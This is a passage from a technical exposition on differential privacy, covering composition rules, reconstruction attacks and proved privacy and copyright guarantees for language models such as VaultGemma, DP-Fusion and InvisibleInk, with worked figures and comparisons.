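Suppose the hospital answers k questions with fresh noise, each with pure ε-differential privacy. The probability of the whole list of answers is a product of k terms, one for each answer. Each term changes by at most a factor of e^ε between neighbouring datasets, so the product changes by at most a factor of e^(kε). Under this rule, called *basic composition*, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10.

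That total is the limit for the most revealing list of answers. In the example with counts of 130 and 131, an answer below 130 multiplies the odds of the lower count by e^0.1, and an answer above 131 multiplies the odds of the higher count by the same factor. If a user asks for this count 100 times, the odds change by the full e^10 only if all 100 answers fall on the same side. If the true count is 130, the probability that all the answers fall below it is about 10⁻³⁰. Normally the answers fall on both sides, and their effects on the odds largely cancel.

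*Advanced composition* takes account of this. The privacy loss of an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two datasets. It lies between −ε and ε, and its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1). Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of such bounded quantities can stray from its average. It follows that k answers together satisfy (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy with

ε′ = ε √( 2k ln(1/δ′) ) + kε(e^ε − 1)

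For k = 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the total ε is 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85. If each answer has a δ, the total failure probability is kδ + δ′.

*Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015) states the formula with the second term halved, which lowers the total to 5.3. Cuff and Yu's exact maximum for the average privacy loss also gives a total of 5.3. At ε = 0.1, that maximum is 0.0050 per answer, about half of the 0.0105 in the formula above.

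| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition | Advanced, second term halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.4 |

For a few answers, basic composition gives the lower total. With these settings the original advanced formula overtakes it at 29 answers.

Even a total ε of 5.9 is a weak guarantee, because it allows a user's confidence that a patient is included to rise from 50% to 99.7%. The typical leak can be much smaller. A user who knows all the other records and asks for the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1 can correctly guess whether the last patient is included about 69% of the time.

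A hospital can also fix the total ε first and then calculate the ε for each answer. To keep the total for 100 answers at 1, basic composition allows an ε of 0.01 per answer, so the noise on each count averages 100 in size. Advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁵ allows about 0.02, which halves the noise. Part of this gain requires accepting a nonzero δ. De proved that, for small ε and large enough datasets, some sets of k questions require noise proportional to k/ε under pure differential privacy, even though one record barely affects each true answer.

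### Adaptive queries and a shared budget

Both composition rules hold for adaptive queries, where the user chooses each question based on the answers so far. The user sees nothing else of the data, so given those answers, the choice doesn't depend on which of two neighbouring datasets the hospital holds. The noise in each new answer is independent of the earlier noise, so the answer again changes the odds by at most a factor of e^ε.

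A limit on mutual information covers adaptive queries only if it holds for every posterior the user might reach. Differential privacy meets this condition automatically because the probability ratio it bounds does not depend on the user's beliefs. Zhu and colleagues limit mutual information instead, so they have to update the posterior after every answer and adjust the noise to it.

Advanced composition also covers a person whose data appears in many databases, even if the user can influence what the later ones contain. Suppose 10,000 databases each hold a record about the same person, and the total ε should stay at 1. Basic composition allows each database an ε of 0.0001 for all its answers together. Advanced composition allows each about 0.002, again with δ′ = 10⁻⁵.

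Once the hospital has used up its privacy budget, it must stop answering queries. If it fixes the noise levels in advance, this refusal reveals nothing about the patients, because users can calculate for themselves when the budget will run out. All users share one budget for the dataset, so they gain nothing by sharing answers or opening extra accounts. However, one person with many questions can use up the budget for everyone.

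### Processing the answers

Users can process the answers in any way without weakening the guarantee, as long as they have no further access to the data. If a user applies a rule to the output, the result falls in a set S exactly when the original output falls in the set of outputs that the rule maps into S. The definition's probability bound already applies to that set of outputs. This property, called *post-processing*, corresponds to the data-processing inequality for mutual information.

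Approximate differential privacy holds after post-processing too, because its definition limits every set of answers and not just single ones. The pointwise limit with exceptions that Saeidian and colleagues studied can fail after post-processing.

The same property lets the hospital round 129.6 to 130 or replace a negative count with 0 without weakening the privacy guarantee. If the output is a language model trained with differential privacy, every reply users later get from it also counts as processing.

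### Several records at once

A guarantee for one record becomes weaker for a group. If two datasets differ in k records, we can turn one into the other by changing one record at a time, and each change can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε. The guarantee for all k records together is therefore kε. If ε = 0.1 for one record, it is 0.5 for a family of five with one record each. If a hospital stores each visit as a separate record, it is 2 for a patient with 20 visits, so anyone who states an ε should also state what counts as one record.

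With approximate differential privacy, the failure probability for a group of k records grows to as much as k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. For 100 records, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is above 1, so the definition guarantees nothing for the group.

Advanced composition brings no such saving for groups. The noise in 100 answers partly hides one patient, but 100 patients who all have the condition shift a single count at ε = 0.1 by 100, ten times the average noise. That one answer is enough to tell, 99.7% of the time, whether these patients are in the dataset. Noise large enough to hide such a change would leave the count of little use.

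### Why the budget has to be finite

A hospital cannot avoid a budget by adding a little noise to each answer and then answering without limit. Dinur and Nissim proved this in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), and their result later led to the definition of differential privacy. They considered a dataset with one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether the person has a condition. Each question asks how many people in a chosen subset have a 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to E.

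If a user has answers for every possible subset, any guess at the dataset that fits them all is wrong about at most 4E people. For the subset of people who have a 0 but whom the guess marks as 1, the guessed total exceeds the true total by the number of people in the subset. Both totals are within E of the published answer, so the subset contains at most 2E people. The same argument applies to people who have a 1 but whom the guess marks as 0, which brings the maximum to 4E. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of answers with an error of 5% of n, for which the guess is right about at least 80% of the people.

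This version requires 2ⁿ answers, which nobody could collect even for 100 people. But if the errors are well below √n, an efficient algorithm can recover nearly all the bits from the answers to a number of random questions proportional to n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the dataset. If those people are a random sample from a larger population, chance alone causes errors of about this size, so noise small enough for a statistician to ignore may not protect anyone in the dataset.

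The result has several conditions:

- The user must know enough about the people, such as their ages and postcodes, to ask about many different subsets.
- The questions must be varied. Counts for separate groups do not meet this condition, nor do threshold questions, such as how many people are under a certain age.
- Most of the answers must be accurate, but not all. Cohen and colleagues report that 51% is enough for a user with unlimited computing power and 75% for an efficient calculation.

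The efficient version of the result does not hold for larger errors, but larger errors alone do not make the data private. If a hospital answered every question from a random half of its records, no user could reconstruct the whole dataset, but the answers might expose everyone in that half. Reconstruction is also a danger in practice. The US Census Bureau demonstrated it on a large scale in 2018 and adopted differential privacy for data from the 2020 census as a result.

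This result implies a minimum for ε. Suppose the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If changing one bit alters the probability of any list of answers by at most a factor of e^ε, a user can guess each bit correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For the user to get 80% of the bits right on average, the total ε must be at least ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and for 99% it must be at least ln 99 ≈ 4.6. A system therefore cannot keep giving accurate answers to varied questions while its total ε stays small.

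### The guarantee in bits

Differential privacy also bounds the leakage measures introduced earlier. If the secret is whether one record is present and all the others are fixed, the channel has two rows, and ε-differential privacy limits its leakage capacity to ε · log₂ e ≈ 1.44ε bits, or about 0.14 bits at ε = 0.1.

Mutual information is lower because it averages over the answers. Cuff and Yu prove that, for a user who knows all the other records, the answers carry at most the smaller of ε and ε² nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) about the remaining one, whatever the prior. Their sharpest version, about ε²/2 nats for small ε, gives 0.0072 bits per answer at ε = 0.1, or at most 0.72 bits for 100 adaptive queries. The Fano bound then implies that a user who starts from even odds needs at least 128 answers to be right 99% of the time. With Laplace noise on the same count, the user would actually need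 about 2,200.

Answers can leak much more about the whole dataset than about any one record, and they must do so to be useful. Under pure differential privacy, they leak at most nε nats about all n records together. For 1,000 patients at ε = 0.1, that limit is 144 bits. De proved that approximate differential privacy gives a far weaker limit on this total, even if δ is tiny.

The limits for a single record assume either that the user knows all the other records or that the records are independent. Saeidian and colleagues prove that pure ε-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit of ε nats on the pointwise maximal leakage about each record, under every prior that treats the records as independent. If the records are correlated, the leakage about one record can come arbitrarily close to the leakage from publishing it. Suppose an infection has reached either all 100 members of a ship's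 crew or none, and the user considers both equally likely. From one noisy count of the infected at ε = 0.1, the user can infer every member's status with 99.7% reliability.

A stricter definition, *free-lunch privacy*, covers correlated records by limiting the ratio between every pair of datasets, not just neighbouring ones. This is equivalent to limiting the leakage capacity of the whole dataset. To count the infected among 1,000 patients at ε = 0.1, the Laplace mechanism would then need to add noise with an average magnitude of 10,000.

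## Guarantees that have been proved for model outputs

A hospital can prove a privacy guarantee for its counts because it knows exactly how it randomises them. Developers can prove similar guarantees for a language model by controlling the randomness during training or when the model produces each word. Researchers have proved guarantees for training records and for texts in a model's context, and have tried to do the same for copyrighted works. Every such proof compares two situations, such as training with and without one record, and covers only secrets that differ between them.

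### Noise during training

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters under differential privacy throughout training. The secret is whether a particular sequence of 1,024 tokens was in the training data. The proof compares the actual training with the same training on data where that sequence is blank.

In ordinary training, a program computes a gradient for each sequence in a batch, which is the change to the parameters that would help the model predict that sequence. It then moves the parameters by the average gradient. The private version first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which limits the effect of any one sequence. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients, with a standard deviation of 0.61C in every direction.

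One such update would hide a sequence poorly, because an observer who knew everything else could tell whether the sequence was in the batch 79% of the time. Much of the protection comes from drawing the batches at random. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion sequences, and a batch holds about 518,000, so a given sequence has a chance of about 1 in 25,000 of being in any one batch. Over 100,000 updates it is used about four times, and the observer does not know when. After adding up the privacy losses of all the updates, the team got an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

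Every later reply is computed only from the finished parameters, so the total stays at 2 no matter how many questions users ask or how they adapt them. Google has released the model, and the guarantee also holds against people who download it.

At ε = 2, a user who starts from even odds can become at most 88% sure that a sequence was in the data. The guarantee is stronger for details that are hard to guess. If a single sequence contains a random ten-digit number, a user who can ask unlimited questions has at most an 8.5 in 10 billion chance of naming it, compared with 1 in 10 billion for a blind guess.

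The value of δ is less reassuring. Multiplied by 12.7 billion sequences, it comes to 1.4, so the definition would also allow a program that published one or two sequences in full. With bell-curve noise, protection weakens gradually rather than failing completely for a few sequences, and the same training also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a larger ε.

Repetition is a more serious problem. Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy of a sequence as a separate record. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which allows a user's odds to grow by a factor of 1.2 million. A long document also fills several sequences, and a phone number may appear on many web pages. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which its developers built without differential privacy.

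To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas all the other Gemma models they compared had produced some. The true rate for such samples is therefore probably below 3 in a million.

Training with this noise requires a lot of computation. Across a billion parameters, the noise forms a random vector about 19,000 times as long as C. The gradients can outweigh it only if the batch is large and many gradients point in similar directions. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to fit larger batches, and used 2,048 processors.

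The resulting model performs about as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, and much worse than Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also compares the three models by factual accuracy, which is the share of a reply's statements that a reference source supports. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
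|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is largest on trivia. This is consistent with the training method, because the noise added during training makes it hard to learn a fact that appears in only a few sequences. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

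Developers can save effort by applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows the main one. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the data used in the main stage unprotected, including anything the model has already memorized.

### Noise in each answer

Zhu and colleagues limit mutual information by adding noise to the answers, and only as much as is needed for each answer. They call this approach PAC privacy (for "probably approximately correct"). Noise in the parameters, by contrast, can affect every answer, even one that would have been the same whichever records the developer had used.

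One proof covers a setup in which researchers form 128 subsets from a pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each subset. They then choose one subset at random and keep the choice secret. Before seeing any answers, a user who knows the pool and all the subsets, but not the choice, has an even chance of correctly guessing whether a given record is in the chosen subset. The proof sets an upper limit on how much the answers can improve that chance.

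For each question, the developer first collects the answers of all 128 models. Suppose the answers are numbers with variance v, and each may leak at most b nats. The developer then adds bell-curve noise with variance v/(2b) to the chosen model's answer. Battiston, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIMD-PAC-DB*, use this rule for database queries. The leak is at most

½ ln(1 + 2b) ≤ b

In *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove that the upper bound on the leak is exact only if the noisy answer follows a bell curve. Otherwise the true leak is smaller, so a developer who relies on the bound adds more noise than necessary.

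To cover adaptive questions, the developer updates the probabilities of the 128 subsets after each answer and uses them to calculate v for the next question. By the chain rule, T answers then leak at most Tb nats. An earlier method without this tracking either had a limit that grew with the square of the number of questions or needed much more noise.

With b = 2⁻³², a million answers leak at most B = 10⁶ × 2⁻³² = 0.000233 nats. Let p be the user's chance of guessing correctly whether a record is in the chosen subset. Since the user starts from even odds, Fano's inequality gives

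ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≤ B

For p close to one half, the left side is approximately 2(p − ½)². It follows that

p ≤ ½ + √(B/2) = 0.5 + 0.0108 = 51.08%

The user's advantage grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions only double it. After about 477 million questions, the limit reaches 73%, the level that differential privacy guarantees at ε = 1.

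Zhu and colleagues tested the method on classification tasks, including CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | All data, no noise | Half the data, no noise | Half the data, b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 97.37 | 95.80 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 84.02 | 77.79 | 56.11 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 87.10 | 85.13 | 69.10 |
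| Income above $50,000, 2 classes | 87.39 | 87.17 | 85.84 |

Tightening b from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.11 percentage points. The drop is small because v is zero when all 128 models choose the same class, so the method needs no noise. If even one model disagrees, the noise at 2⁻³² is about 4,000 times as large as the difference between the two classes, which makes the answer practically a coin toss between them, but it was already close to a coin toss at 2⁻¹⁶.

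For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 72.32% on CIFAR-10 for an image classifier trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and no public photographs. That guarantee is broader because it holds for every dataset and an unlimited number of questions, while PAC privacy treats the pool as known. The limit of 51.08% therefore doesn't cover what a user might learn about who is in the pool. For example, a user can repeat a question to find out whether the 128 models agree, which depends on the pool but not on the secret choice.

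The limit also applies only to the average leak across runs, so a limit of 0.000233 nats would allow a program to reveal the chosen subset outright in about one run in 21,000. Bell-curve noise spreads the leak more evenly across runs, but the limit on mutual information alone does not guarantee this.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well an ideal reader could infer membership from answers to questions about records in the pool. At b = 2⁻³², this reader did no better than chance after a million questions, but at b = 2⁻¹² it identified the members perfectly after 600,000.

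The privacy budget eventually runs out, but a developer can use the noisy answers to train a new model. Zhu and colleagues had the protected system label 210,000 public images, kept the 40% that passed a confidence test, and trained a classifier on them. It scored 91.86% on CIFAR-10, better than the noisy answers. Users can query the classifier without limit because its answers draw on the private data only through those labels, whose privacy loss has already been counted. The chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the private training data stays below 50.49%.

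This method requires 128 trained models and 128 predictions per question. For databases, Battiston and colleagues compute the results for 64 subsets in a single query, which takes about twice as long as an unprotected one. Their system can draw new subsets for every query, which gives each query its own budget, but the guarantee then covers only one query at a time. Zhu and colleagues point out that a record is almost certain to be in at least one of many fresh subsets. The probability is 99.9% after ten queries.

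None of these answers is free text. A 500-token reply requires 500 successive choices, and 128 language models would probably disagree on many of them. With a budget as small as 2⁻³² per token, the choice among the proposed tokens would be nearly random whenever the models disagreed. Zhu and colleagues leave longer text to future work.

### Marked words in a document

*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) protects only selected words in a model's context. Someone first marks the sensitive tokens in a document, such as names, dates and case numbers, and sorts them into groups. The secret is the content of a group, and the proof compares the model's output with and without it.

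To choose each token of a reply, the model computes two sets of probabilities. One is based on a public version of the document, in which placeholders of equal length replace all marked tokens, and the other on a version that restores one group. The program mixes them:

λ · p_private + (1 − λ) · p_public

The program uses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public probabilities. The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which resembles KL divergence but gives more weight to large probability ratios. If there are several groups, the program averages their mixtures before drawing a token.

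Suppose the model gives the right birth year a probability of 1% with the public version and 90% with the dates restored. With one group and the loosest setting that Thareja and colleagues tested, λ is about 3.6%, and the mixture gives the right year a probability of 4.2%.

The privacy loss grows with every token. In an experiment on European court cases, with paraphrases of up to 900 tokens, the total ε ranged from 16 to 66 at δ = 0.001. Even ε = 16 would allow a user's odds to grow almost nine-million-fold, so the proved limit offers hardly any protection. Part of this ε comes from a loose conversion from Rényi divergence, which adds 6.9 even when λ is zero and the output does not depend on the marked tokens.

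Measured leakage was much lower. An attacker had to choose the true content of a group from five candidates, so blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The strongest attack succeeded 63% of the time on paraphrases of the unprotected document and 26% to 29% of the time with DP-Fusion. It still succeeded 28% of the time when the model received only the public version. That excess over 20% cannot come from the marked tokens, so the surrounding text probably makes some candidates more plausible than others.

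DP-Fusion preserved only slightly more of the original than removing the marked tokens did. Thareja and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts the original document perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse. Perplexity was 1.03 with the full document, 1.46 with the marked tokens removed, and between 1.42 and 1.46 with DP-Fusion. A language model that judged which paraphrases kept more information preferred DP-Fusion to simple removal 56% of the time at the loosest setting. Two earlier methods with formal guarantees did much worse, with perplexities of at least 3.9.

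If nobody marks a sensitive token, it stays in the public version. Both sets of probabilities then depend on it, the guarantee does not cover it, and the model may copy it into the reply. A standard tagging program missed 3.9% of the sensitive items in the court cases. If misses are independent at that rate, a document with 50 such items has an 86% chance of containing at least one unmarked item.

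For each token, DP-Fusion runs the model once on the public version and once more for each group. A hospital could do this extra computation just once by producing a protected paraphrase and answering all later questions from it. Those answers would not weaken the guarantee, because they would be based only on the paraphrase. If the hospital instead used DP-Fusion to answer each question from the original document, ε would keep growing with the total number of tokens.

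### Whole reference texts

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) protects whole texts, so nobody has to mark individual words. The program gives a model several private reference texts, such as hospital discharge notes, and generates a new text that resembles them. The proof compares running this procedure on all the references with running it after replacing one of them with an empty text.

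The method works with logits, the scores from which a model computes token probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to the other tokens by e, or about 2.7. For each of B references, the program calculates how far that text shifts every logit from its public value, the value without any reference. It limits each shift to between −C and C, averages the shifts over all references, and adds the average to the public logits. It divides the result by the temperature τ, which controls how random the choice is, and draws the next token.

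A single reference can change an averaged logit by at most C/B. The guarantee therefore needs no added noise, because the ordinary random choice of tokens hides such small changes. For a text of T tokens, the total privacy loss is

ρ = T C² / (2B²τ²)

Here ρ is the budget in a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. By a standard conversion, ε = 10 with δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a ρ of about 1.35. With seven references, 500 tokens and a temperature of 1, C can then be about 0.51. At that value, one reference can raise the probability of any token by at most 16%. Basic composition would give a total ε of about 74 for the same text.

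Unlikely tokens spoil long texts, so many systems exclude them. If the exclusions depended on the private references, a token might be possible with a certain reference and impossible without it, and the privacy loss from choosing it would be infinite. Vinod and colleagues therefore base the list of permitted tokens on the public logits alone, and extend it slightly to include every token that a single reference could have moved into the top group.

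MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts match real ones, with 100% as the best possible score. On discharge notes, a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 68.6% without any private references. At ε = 10, it scored 72.0% with seven references and 75.0% with 31. At ε = 1, it scored 66.9% with seven references, which is no better than with none. The method needs B + 1 model runs per token, about an eighth of what an earlier method needed for similar quality.

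Each reference in this experiment contributed to only one generated text, so the 1,000 texts did not use up a shared budget. An assistant that answered 100 questions from the same seven references would have to divide C by 10 to keep ε at 10. Its replies would then be almost the same as without the references. Vinod and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover leaks from the model's own training data. It also does not protect secrets in the user's instructions, because the instructions affect the public logits.

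### Copyrighted works

A model can also reproduce a copyrighted work from its training data. To prove copying under US law, the copyright holder must show that the new work is substantially similar to the original and that its maker had access to the original. In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed *near access-freeness*, which compares a model with one trained without the work. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work c, prompt x and output y,

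p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_c(y | x)

where safe_c is a model trained without c. If the safe model would produce something substantially similar to c with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a model with k = 10 does so with a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁷.

Developers can build a model of this kind by splitting the data so that each work is in only one half, then training a model on each half. For every output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these so that they add up to 1. One of the two models was trained without c, and the combined model can give an output a higher probability than that model does only because of the rescaling. If the smaller probabilities add up to 1/4, rescaling multiplies them by 4, so k is 2 for that prompt.

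In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that near access-freeness does not rule out word-for-word copying. In one counterexample, the prompt contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose the model trained on each half of the data returns a stored work whenever a prompt matches that work's ideas. The model whose half contains the work c gives c a probability of 1 and every other output a probability of 0. The other model gives c a tiny probability. After rescaling, c is the only possible output, so the combined model always returns it. The combined model still meets the definition because the bound k depends on the prompt and is enormous for this one.

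Even with the same small k for every prompt, a model can still leak its training data to a user who asks many questions. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss. At k = 0.1, another model may give heads a probability of up to 53.6%. That model can encode one bit of the training data for each prompt by slightly favoring heads or tails. A user who repeats a prompt about 1,050 times can read its bit with 99% reliability, and can recover the whole dataset by using enough different prompts.

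Both examples use models built to defeat the definition, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But a guarantee should exclude training that Cohen calls *tainted*, which lets someone who knows only a work's ideas use the model to copy protected text, whatever the dataset contains.

Cohen's alternative follows the clean-room practice in software development, in which engineers receive a product's specifications but never the product. For each copyrighted work c, the clean-room model is one trained after the developer has removed c and everything derived from it. A user is *β-blameless* if, with such a model, the chance of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any copyrighted work outside the training data, is at most β. Training is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user of the real model has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted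 work. The guarantee covers everything the user does with the model, including asking any number of adaptive questions, and allows for what the user knows from elsewhere.

Differential privacy can provide this guarantee if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. Removing that item changes only one record, so a blameless user copies the work with a probability of at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works represented in the data, plus β for all works outside it, gives

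κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

Cohen applies this to ε = 5 and 200,000 works. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, while a famous novelist might accept only one in a billion. Even with δ = 0, the formula requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novel. Cohen's figures, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are too high for these settings. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, which would barely meet the requirement for the toast and would not meet the one for the novel.

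A golden dataset is also hard to create. VaultGemma's data does not qualify, because some documents appear several times and long ones span several sequences. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning, but sees no hope of making one large enough to train a language model from scratch.

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the provider pays for an output that infringes copyright if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can establish this by examining the data.

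## Why these guarantees do not cover a model's general knowledge

Differential privacy protects a copyrighted work only if at most one item in the training data derives from it. General science doesn't meet this condition, because hundreds of documents may state or imply the same fact. For example, a developer might want to withhold the melting point of an alloy that 200 training documents mention.

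### A fact has no neighbouring dataset

A guarantee for one person's record can be proved by comparing the model's answers with those it would give if the training data lacked that record. If 200 training documents give an alloy's melting point, removing one leaves 199 that still do. The model learns the melting point from either dataset, so its answers about the alloy hardly differ, and the guarantee holds even if the model states the melting point to everyone who asks. Even a program that ignores its data and always prints the melting point satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.

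To hide the fact, the developer would need a guarantee that covers removing all 200 documents together. Group privacy provides one, but at ε = 0.5 per document it lets a user's odds grow by a factor of up to e^(200 × 0.5) = e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³. A user who gave the right temperature a probability of one in a billion could become practically certain of it, so the guarantee offers no practical protection. Reducing the total to ε = 1 would require an ε of 0.005 per document, and the model could then learn very little from any other set of 200 documents either.

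Google published figures of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence for VaultGemma. By the formula for groups, the failure probability exceeds 1 at 12 sequences, so these figures provide no guarantee for a fact that 12 sequences support. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* likewise says that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain.

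Tests with repeated texts fit this description. Diwan, Wang and Alabi report in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that VaultGemma exactly reproduced 7.6% of about 14,500 texts that each occur at least five times in a public corpus. Google's own test on random training samples had found no reproduced texts. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without the noise, reproduced 10.9%. One of the texts that VaultGemma completed was a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that general knowledge would not help to predict. Diwan and colleagues accept that these results are consistent with a guarantee for single records.

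### General facts are supposed to get through

The designers of differential privacy wanted researchers to be able to learn general facts. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a health insurer that learns from a clinical study how smoking affects lung disease. The insurer raises premiums for smokers, including Alice, whether or not she took part.

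Suppose the study has 10,000 patients. Of the 2,000 smokers, 300 have lung disease, and of the 8,000 non-smokers, 80 do. The hospital publishes the number of sick and healthy people in each group with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which changes each count by 10 on average. The insurer can still estimate a smoker's risk at 15%, with an error of about half a percentage point. Without separate counts for smokers, it would have used the overall average of 3.8%. Alice's record changes one count by 1, so the estimate would be almost the same without it.

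Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare the posterior a user reaches from the actual answers with the one the user would have reached if the program had run without Alice's data. They prove that under pure differential privacy, the probabilities these two posteriors assign to any statement differ by at most e^ε − 1, whatever the user believed beforehand. At ε = 0.1, that is 10.5 percentage points. There is no similar limit on how much the user's beliefs can change from prior to posterior. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), such a limit would treat learning general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer, as a privacy violation.

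This distinction mattered in a dispute over the 2020 US Census. Critics of the Census Bureau predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with data protected by differential privacy as with data from the Bureau's older method, which the critics took as a sign of weak protection. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the predictions rely on patterns in the population, and that calling them a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack".

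*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains another way to separate personal details from general facts, which is to assume a user who already knows every record except one. This user can work out the effect of smoking from the other 9,999 patients, so only Alice's details remain to be learned. For a language model, the same user would know every training document but one, and would therefore already know the alloy's melting point. The calculated leak is then zero, although a real user may learn the melting point from the model.

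### What a user knows from elsewhere

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stricter goal that a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can achieve this against every user. The obstacle is auxiliary information, which is what the user knows from elsewhere.

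In their example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. A user who has read that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can then calculate her height. The remark alone reveals little, and the database need not contain any data about Gross.

The general proof constructs a similar remark for any useful database. It starts with answers that the user could not have predicted and extracts from them a string of nearly random bits, the same length as the secret. It then adds these bits to the secret, much as the earlier example added a random digit to a secret one. The user learns almost nothing from the sum alone. But a user who also gets the answers can extract the same bits and subtract them to recover the secret.

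The result has three main conditions:

- The answers must be hard to predict. For a secret of ℓ bits, they need a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ bits plus a margin.
- The data must contain a secret that a user is unlikely to find from the answers alone.
- The user must have the right auxiliary information. In the proof, it comes from someone who knows the data.

For a PIN written as 14 bits, the proof applies if the answers have a min-entropy of at least 62 bits. A user with the auxiliary information and all the exact answers can find the PIN with certainty, while someone with only the auxiliary information has at most a 0.12% chance. Noise does not remove the problem, because a second version of the proof covers approximate answers that have a higher min-entropy. Limits on the user's computing power don't help either, because the calculation is quick.

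Dwork and Naor call the user in their proof "arguably contrived", but ordinary remarks can have the same effect. Suppose someone reads in a leaked note that a company's secret alloy melts 40 degrees below a common steel. If a model correctly tells them the steel's melting point, they can work out the alloy's. A developer who promised that the model would never help anyone learn a forbidden fact would have to anticipate every such note.

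### No useful answer is safe for every prior

Dwork and Naor's result holds even if all users start from the same known prior. In 2011, Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved a separate result, the no-free-lunch theorem, about guarantees that must hold for every prior. Saeidian and colleagues summarise it as showing that such a guarantee makes it impossible to tell different versions of the data apart, which leaves the answers essentially useless.

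For any harmless question and any forbidden one, there is a prior under which the answer to the first reveals the answer to the second. Suppose a user considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, a certain chemical reaction is dangerous and the capital of Australia is Canberra. In the other, the reaction is safe and the capital is Sydney. This is an odd belief, but a guarantee for every prior has to cover it, and a user who holds it would learn from a truthful answer about the capital whether the reaction is dangerous. To keep the user's odds from changing by more than a factor of e^0.1, the model could name the right capital at most 52.5% of the time. The same limit would apply to any other question with two possible answers.

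The limit in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* therefore means that a developer has to choose which priors to cover. Leaving out strange priors is reasonable, but the leaked note about the alloy shows that a user can have good reasons to connect two facts that the developer considers unrelated.

### Protecting only what is specific to a case

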